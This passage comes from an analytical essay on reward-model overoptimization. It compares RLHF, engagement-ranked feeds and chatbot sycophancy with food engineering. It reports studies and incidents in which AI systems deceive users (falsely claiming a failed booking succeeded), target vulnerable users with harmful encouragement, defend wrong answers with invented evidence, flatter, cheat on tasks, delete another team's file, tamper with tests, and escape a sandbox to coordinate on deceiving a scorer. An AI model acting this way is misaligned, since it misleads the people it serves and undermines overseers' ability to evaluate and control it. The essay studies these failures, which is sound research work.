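| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Average quality rises and then falls, like the gold score. At first, training mainly replaces the second answer with the first, whose reward is 0.14 higher. The third answer's reward is only 0.02 higher than the first's, so that difference matters only when the penalty is very weak. Best-of-n gives a similar result, with an average quality of 0.84 when choosing from 4 answers and 0.47 when choosing from 100.

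The example shows how a reward model can be useful under mild optimization and harmful under strong optimization. But Gans chose the numbers to make the answer with the strongest cue also the worst, so the example isn't evidence that real reward models behave this way.

### Extremal failure and heavy-tailed errors

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimization pushes a policy towards kinds of answer that the reward model's training data hardly covered. A KL penalty is meant to prevent this by lowering the reward for unusual answers, but Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Their result agrees with general models of noisy proxies, including those reviewed in *Take Goodhart Seriously*.

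Suppose the original policy's answers score above any level $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, which is a heavy tail. Training could make 1% of answers score above 1,000 and leave the rest as they were. This would raise the average reward by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence of 0.08 from the original policy. Training could instead make 0.001% of answers score above a million. The average reward would again rise by about 10 points or more, but the KL divergence would be only 0.00015.

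Rarer and more extreme answers can therefore keep the reward high while the penalty shrinks towards zero. If errors cause the extreme scores, true quality hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

With a light tail, the penalty works much better. If the probability of scoring above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, both changes would have a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a weak enough penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

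Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for strings with extremely high scores. A policy that output the highest-scoring string from this search 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to have been a serious problem in these models. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible text, and they think real errors probably do depend on quality.

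*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of extreme scores. The paper proves that the average reward then can't grow without limit at a fixed distance from the starting policy. The proof covers tails somewhat heavier than $e^{-t}$, but not power laws such as $1/t^2$. It also applies only to the reward, and limiting the reward doesn't guarantee good answers.

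### Causal failure and misled raters

Like a confident tone, longer answers and agreement with the user can raise a policy's reward without improving the answer. Wang and colleagues describe such features as easier to produce than better reasoning, so training tends to amplify them.

The problem often starts with the human raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. A reward model trained on raters' choices can learn the same biases.

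Wen and colleagues tested whether training on such rewards makes people worse at spotting mistakes. In one task, a policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In another task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. Neither group knew whether the work came from before or after training.

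| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 18.3 percentage points more after |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. After training, the policy more often defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for.

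The evaluators earned $3 for each correct judgement and $1.50 for each incorrect one, so they had good reason to look for the truth, and we can't explain these results by saying they just preferred a persuasive style. However, they had little time, and the policies were small models with about 7 billion parameters. Experts with more time might do better, while a stronger policy might be harder to catch.

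*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar conflict between ratings and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%. But on a marketplace test, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements.

Causal failure can also occur without training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a 2026 prompt-search experiment by Wahi. One change raised measured "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

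In these experiments, a cue became stronger, but the quality it should signal did not increase. The experiments don't show that the answers lost any of that quality, since correctness stayed about the same in Wen's experiment.

### Both failures in one training run

To test the thesis on a policy, researchers would need to check whether a cue such as length goes beyond its range in the reward model's training data, and whether correctness falls in the same run. No one seems to have measured both in a run with a learned reward model.

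One earlier experiment may come close. Wen and colleagues mention 2023 work by Singhal and others, in which a reward model learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. A policy trained against it gave long, lower-quality answers. But Wen and colleagues give no figures for either change.

The clearest measurements come from *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), which used a hand-made score instead of a learned reward model. Sahoo and Shenk trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended only on length and the number of citations and of legal terms, not on whether the answer was correct.

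| Measurement on 320 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct answers, out of those with an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Both failures happened together because the extra length and the answer had to fit within the same limit of 256 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. The score rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Training therefore pushed responses to the limit, which cut off the answer at the end. Similarly, in the nutrient example, flavouring uses money that could have paid for the nutrient.

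The loss may be more superficial than it looks. When the policy did give an answer, it was right more often than before, but it gave only about 35 answers, and in a smaller sample it got only one out of five right. A higher limit would bring back many of the missing answers if the limit had cut them off, but not if the policy had learned not to commit to an answer. Sahoo and Shenk say that their results can't distinguish these explanations.

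The experiment shows that a compound failure can happen when a reward ignores the goal completely. Learned reward models usually give correctness some weight, so they may do better. But in the nutrient example, a customer who noticed the nutrient still received none unless they gave it enough weight.

A stronger test would be to train policies against a learned reward model, recording the length, tone and correctness of their outputs throughout, and then repeat the training with a reward model that ignores length. If the thesis is right, correctness should fall less in the second run, unless the policy finds another cue that is just as easy to produce.

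### Ensembles and better reward models

One remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their average or lowest score. Suppose three models score a strange answer 9, 2 and 3, and all score an ordinary answer 6. The strange answer would win under the first model alone, but it loses on the average and the lowest score.

Ensembles help when the models make different mistakes, but if all three learned from people who preferred long answers, they may all overrate length. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimization. According to the title of one paper they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

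*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to make reward models rely less on features, such as length and style, that merely accompany preferred answers. This targets causal failure directly, but the paper's impact statement says that results in practice will depend on the quality of the preference data. If raters reward an error because they can't recognize it, making the score independent of length won't help.

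Giving a reward model more information can help it detect errors it would otherwise miss. *ContextRL* (2026) collected 30,000 wrong responses that a reward model had confidently approved, and had reward models judge them again with different amounts of reference material. The reward models caught more of the errors when they had more material. With some exceptions, policies also learned more from training examples without such errors.

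This fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, in which an evaluator facing cheap fakes needs a new feature to judge by.

### Fresh labels

Developers can also pause training periodically, ask people to compare the policy's latest answers, and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 4.5$, one round would give a gold score of about 1.8 and four rounds about 4.3. The estimate assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and the formula must fail if the rounds become too short.

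Fresh labels correct the reward model on the kinds of outputs the policy now produces, so they should help mainly with extremal failure. They help less with the raters' own mistakes. If training has made wrong answers more convincing, as in Wen's experiment, new labels from the same kind of rater may confirm the error.

It also matters which answers people label. Twenty answers from the original policy in Gans's example would miss the third answer about two times in three. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose a method called envelope sampling to deal with this problem:

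1. Work out which answers a policy would give after training against the current, flawed reward model.
2. Draw a sample of those answers, with extra weight on the rarer ones.
3. Ask experts to label the sample.
4. Correct the reward model, then train the original policy against it.

They analyse a case with one good answer and many bad ones that the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 bad answers together make up 1% of the original policy's output. With 7,000 labels on ordinary answers, there is at least a 95% chance of missing about a dozen of the bad ones, and strong enough training would then favour the missed answers. Envelope sampling needs only about 1,540 labels to have a 95% chance of finding all 100. If the bad answers were ten times rarer, even 70,000 ordinary labels would not be enough, but envelope sampling would still need only about 1,540.

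Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested the method on writing clinical notes and on a task designed to produce flattery. Overoptimization persisted when they corrected the reward model with ordinary answers, but decreased when they used envelope samples. The theory assumes that the reward model is already fairly close to the truth, which developers usually can't verify.

### Checkable rewards and their exploits

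For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, so a confident tone won't earn reward for a wrong answer. But Wang and colleagues point out that such checks usually cover only the final result. A policy that guesses the right number and invents the reasoning gets the same reward as one that solved the problem. An AI agent with access to the checking system might also rewrite the tests or tamper with the system's records.

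In Wen's programming experiment, each problem came with an average of 34 tests, but the training reward used only the two simplest. This realistically imitated the student evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the policy produced partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Using all 34 tests would have prevented much of this, but people would first have to write them for every new problem. Wen and colleagues also tried monitoring the policy's internal activity, with a method that had been almost perfect at detecting flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into another model. The method did no better than chance on the misleading outputs that arose from ordinary RLHF.

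## Feeds and chatbots tuned to users' reactions, compared with food

Companies that make social media feeds and chatbots look for whatever keeps people using their products, and they train models to predict or produce the same thing. The company's search and the model's therefore both act on the same human reactions.

On a feed, the usual proxy is *engagement*, meaning reactions such as clicks, replies and time spent looking. A ranking model predicts which posts a user will react to and puts them at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of reaction, including retweeting a post and spending at least two minutes on it. The goal is harder to define, but a reasonable candidate is the posts users would choose to see if they picked them one at a time.

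*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how Google treated hours spent watching YouTube as a sign of how happy viewers were with the videos. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, argued that this rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who stop trusting other media watch more YouTube. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci compared such systems to an automatic school cafeteria that keeps refilling children's plates with sweet, fatty and salty food.

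Tufekci's comparison assumes that the ranking goes beyond what people would choose for themselves. Later research on YouTube gives some reason to doubt this. Milli, Carroll and colleagues note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

### What an engagement feed adds to people's own choices

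To separate the effect of ranking from people's own choices, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that each person's engagement feed would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and rated each one's tone, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

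The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed normal curves, a random political tweet from the engagement feed would be angrier than one from the other feed about 70% of the time, but readers would prefer it only about 45% of the time. The engagement feed also contained more hostility towards readers' political opponents and made readers feel worse about them.

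For political tweets, this comes close to a compound failure, because the cue that attracts reactions is stronger and readers value the tweets less. Across all tweets, anger also rose, but readers said they liked the selection slightly more.

Exaggeration also means something weaker here than it does in food. A ranking model can give angry tweets more of the top places, but it can't make a tweet angrier than its author wrote it. Each angry tweet in a top place displaces one that the reader might have valued more. The limited number of places acts as the budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, but the company saves no money by leaving out the better tweet. Authors may also learn to write angrier tweets because those attract more reactions, but a two-week study can't detect that change.

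People reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the engagement feed, which suggests that the ranking favours strong feelings of any kind. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings for how well they retain users.

Twitter's own experiments showed that people spend more time on the platform when they have the engagement feed. Like repeat purchases, time spent doesn't show whether people enjoy the feed or find it hard to leave. Someone who thinks customers get what they want could still argue that it is better evidence than a survey, where people may give the answer that sounds most respectable.

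What people say they want is an imperfect proxy too. When the researchers re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated wishes, anger and partisanship fell and happiness rose. Hostility also fell, but mainly because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. When the researchers also broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell greatly without readers seeing more from their own side.

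These results come from a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Any lasting effect on attitudes is uncertain, because Guess and colleagues' 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

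### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot companies can easily collect users' reactions by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, trained partly on such feedback. Its replies were noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that they told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), they flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

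OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see a problem, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

During training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one of several changes in the update. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

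A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' reactions, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. At first only the main signal counts. Then three changes each move 15% of the total weight from the main signal to users' reactions. The candid answer still leads by 7.4 to 5.6 after the first change and by 6.8 to 6.2 after the second, but after the third the flattering answer leads by 6.8 to 6.2. Testing each change separately would have shown the candid answer ahead every time.

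OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness as the new reward. The company tried the update on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product, all of which flattery could improve. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it. It later called that decision wrong and promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good.

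This account is good evidence of what the company measured and why it released the update, but weaker evidence of the cause, because OpenAI published neither the weights nor a comparison without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update clearly exaggerated agreement, but OpenAI gave no figures for accuracy, so we can't tell how much substance the answers lost.

Blatant flattery is as easy to notice as a stale biscuit, so the correction came much faster than we would expect for a food that lacks fibre, which is harder to notice. A version that was only slightly too agreeable might have lasted much longer.

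### Training a model on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is rewarded only for users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained by its developer to behave safely. Other models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely, and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising.

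In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded, carried on as if it hadn't tried, or talked the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described temptations such as drugs or violence, and the chatbot began encouraging them. Such replies appeared after only a few rounds of training.

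Real people would often dislike a chatbot that encouraged their worst impulses, so the researchers also ran this setting with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and treat the others properly.

A company that sells everyone the same product would have little reason to offer harmful encouragement. Suppose such encouragement gains 1 point of approval from each vulnerable user and loses 1 point from each of the others. If 2 of 100 users are vulnerable, a company that had to treat them all alike would gain 2 points and lose 98. A snack maker's attentive customers protect inattentive ones in the same way, because both groups buy the same recipe. Similarly, the hotels in Gabaix and Laibson's model hide their prices only if enough guests are careless. Personalized replies remove this protection, because a chatbot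 that can tell users apart gains the 2 points and loses nothing.

The experiment made the vulnerable users easy to recognize, though, because the researchers had another model write background details implying that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The study shows that training can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often real users would reward it.

Williams and colleagues found the manipulative behaviour hard to remove. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced it but improved the model's results on safety tests. Filtering out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

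Developers have also tuned companion chatbots to real users' behaviour. In 2023 Irvine and colleagues described an experiment on the Chai app, where a reward model trained on users' behaviour chose among possible replies. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%. Like time spent on Twitter, these figures don't measure whether people were glad they stayed.

### Models that compete for buyers and votes

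In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, by rewarding messages that beat a competing message. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. Each model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training made the model more likely to produce the more popular one. The table gives results for a variant in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

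| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | Harmful behaviour measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
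| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harmful behaviour became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. People preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), much as the simulated buyers had.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The abstract's figure of 188.6% more disinformation is the rise from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different runs. In the version of Llama with that sales gain, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%.

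Deception doesn't seem to explain most of the success. Llama's pitches misrepresented the product 0.32 percentage points more often after training. Even if every extra misleading pitch won a sale that an accurate pitch would have lost, this would explain only about 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more, while Llama's posts became more popular as they became more accurate. Unless the automated judge missed many misleading messages, the models improved mainly by writing more persuasively in other ways. El and Zou report a strong correlation between success and harmful behaviour in 8 of 10 cases, but each correlation appears to rest on only three versions of one model.

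The simulated buyers never receive the product, so the experiment leaves out the correction that repeat purchases can provide.

### Tests of current chatbots

Newer tests show how finished models treat users, but not which part of their training is responsible. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They were generally good at emotional support and worst at helping people to learn, where they avoided undesirable behaviour only 16.3% of the time. An AI judge scored the conversations, and in 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of them agreed with it.

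The ten models were only 15.9 points apart in how often they were helpful, but 38.6 points apart in how often they avoided harm. One possible reason is that all developers work on help that users can see. A student who gets a finished essay is pleased immediately and may take months to notice what they haven't learned. To test this, researchers would need to compare the same models before and after training on users' reactions.

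Flattery also remains a problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers sycophancy and *dark patterns*, designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released in November 2026, scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns.

### How firms and training processes search

Snack companies and training processes can both select for stronger reactions, but training can test far more options. The Dr Pepper project needed 3,904 tastings. El and Zou's training set of 1,024 products involves 20,480 simulated choices, and nobody had to manufacture anything. Food developers also have to decide which ingredients to vary, whereas training can reinforce flattery that nobody has thought to try.

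However, training a chatbot on users' reactions starts from what the model already does. Williams and colleagues' method could reinforce a lie about a booking only after the model had happened to produce one. A food company can deliberately try something new, as Philip Morris did when it applied a tobacco process to meat. It can also change the price, packaging or shelf position, while an ordinary chatbot can change only its replies.

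The choosers also differ in how they learn. People can learn from a disappointing snack, and even gull chicks lost interest in a red patch that never brought food. A reward model stays the same until developers update it, so one flattering phrase can get a high score thousands of times. Updating it may not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues describe how policies and the models that score them can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

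Feeds fall in between, because users can learn to ignore one kind of post, but the ranking model also learns from whatever they react to next.

### What makes substance costly

A snack maker pays for fruit in every packet, so it saves money each time it uses less. A policy has no grocery bill, but a penalty on KL divergence gives each behaviour something like a price. If a feature appears in a share $p$ of the original policy's answers, the smallest KL divergence that will put it in every answer is

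$$\log \frac{1}{p}.$$

Suppose one answer in 5 sounds confident and one in 10,000 contains a correct proof. The penalty meant to restrain the policy is then 1.6 for making every answer confident and 9.2 for making every answer correct, so it also discourages correctness almost six times as strongly. Even without a penalty, training would encounter confident answers 2,000 times as often as correct proofs.

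This explains why training might find the cue first, but not why training would remove substance the policy already has. If most answers are already correct, keeping them correct takes no extra work. Firms, however, have a motive to remove the expensive ingredient for as long as they sell the product.

A policy may still lose substance if the cue and the substance have to share limited space. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, longer legal responses hit the token limit before they reached an answer. Substance can also lower the score directly. A chatbot can't admit that a booking failed while claiming that it succeeded, whereas a yoghurt can contain both strawberries and flavouring. In the booking experiment, honesty took no more effort than lying, but users disliked hearing the truth, as if customers disliked the taste of real strawberries.

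The developer may have a cost motive even if the policy doesn't. Williams and colleagues point out that companies must pay annotators but get feedback from users for free. A developer that saves money by replacing careful ratings with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback is like a snack maker that substitutes a cheaper ingredient. But OpenAI doesn't mention cost as a reason in its account of the GPT-4o update.

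### What restrains the search and who is harmed

Ingredient prices, laws and concern for their reputation can restrain food companies. KL penalties and fresh labels similarly restrain a chatbot during training, but the developer sets the penalty's strength and decides when to collect the labels. Once a chatbot is on sale, its developer also faces the same pressures as other companies. The safeguards in training did not prevent the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI withdrew it only after looking at how people were using it.

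Developers' choices can make a large difference to how often AI agents cheat, as Gray Swan found when it gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using.

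The rates also vary within companies. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Capable agents can therefore be trained without frequent cheating, although it's unclear from the scores which of the developers' choices made the difference. The estimates are uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but the uncertainty is small compared with the gap between the best and worst models. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

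Cheating on a task differs from exploiting a learned reward model. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The policies in Wen's experiment did neither when they defended wrong answers persuasively. Conversely, an agent might delete another team's file without having trained against a learned reward model. Gray Swan's results are therefore evidence that developers can limit shortcuts, but they don't measure how well developers can limit flattery.

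A test for cheating can also help customers by giving them information that doesn't come from the product. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues similarly publish an "AI Nutrition Label" for each model. Companies may then optimize for the label, as with "low fat" on a food packet. Gray Swan tries to prevent this by keeping its test items private.

Correction also depends on whether the person who chooses is the one harmed, because buyers can't correct a harm by switching products if they don't feel it. Someone who buys a snack for themselves bears much of the harm and has some chance of noticing it. When a reward model approves a wrong answer, the harm falls on whoever later relies on the trained policy. With political posts and campaign statements, much of the harm falls on people who never chose the message. El and Zou note that the public usually bears this harm, and that companies may answer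 for it only if a court finds them liable.

### What "adversarial" means

People use "adversarial" in two senses for these failures. In the narrow sense, used in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, a failure is adversarial only if an agent with its own aims exploits the chooser's proxy. In the broad sense, it is enough that some process selects for the proxy, so that misleading options become more common whether or not anyone wants them to.

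The narrow sense of "adversarial" is more useful. In the broad sense, every optimizer in this subject would be adversarial, including natural selection and the bakeries that copied a popular recipe, so the word would add nothing to "optimizer". Most of the thesis depends only on selection, but some claims about what happens next depend on the optimizer's aims.

| Claim | If there is only selection on the proxy | If there is an agent with its own aims |
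|---|---|---|
| The search will find a cheap way to raise the cue | True if the search happens to try it | Also true if the agent can work it out in advance |
| The substance will disappear | True if it uses up something the cue needs, or lowers the score | Also true if the agent gains by leaving it out |
| Closing one bypass route will lead to another | True while the search continues | True for as long as the agent has the aim and the means |
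| The failure will be hard to detect | True for checks that affected the score | Also true for checks that the agent only expects |

In the second row, firms have a clear financial reason to remove the substance. A policy would remove it only if the cue and the substance conflict, as in the booking experiment, or if the substance would get in the way of the policy's aim.

Selection alone can produce behaviour that looks like a strategy. Williams and colleagues write that the targeting of vulnerable users emerged "without requiring malicious attacker intent". When they gave their trained models a private space to reason in, some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often the models produced distorted justifications for whatever training had rewarded. This reasoning is weak evidence that the models had aims of their own.

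An incident in July 2026 is stronger evidence. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Agents that discuss how to deceive a scorer seem to fit the narrow sense of "adversarial" much better than a chatbot that drifts towards flattery.

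A company can fit either description, and the Lunchables documents don't show which one fits Philip Morris. OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone wanted GPT-4o to flatter people. But a company's responsibility doesn't depend only on its original aim. If it learns that its measure rewards flattery and keeps using that measure unchanged, it has chosen to keep rewarding flattery, even though the policy may still have no aims.
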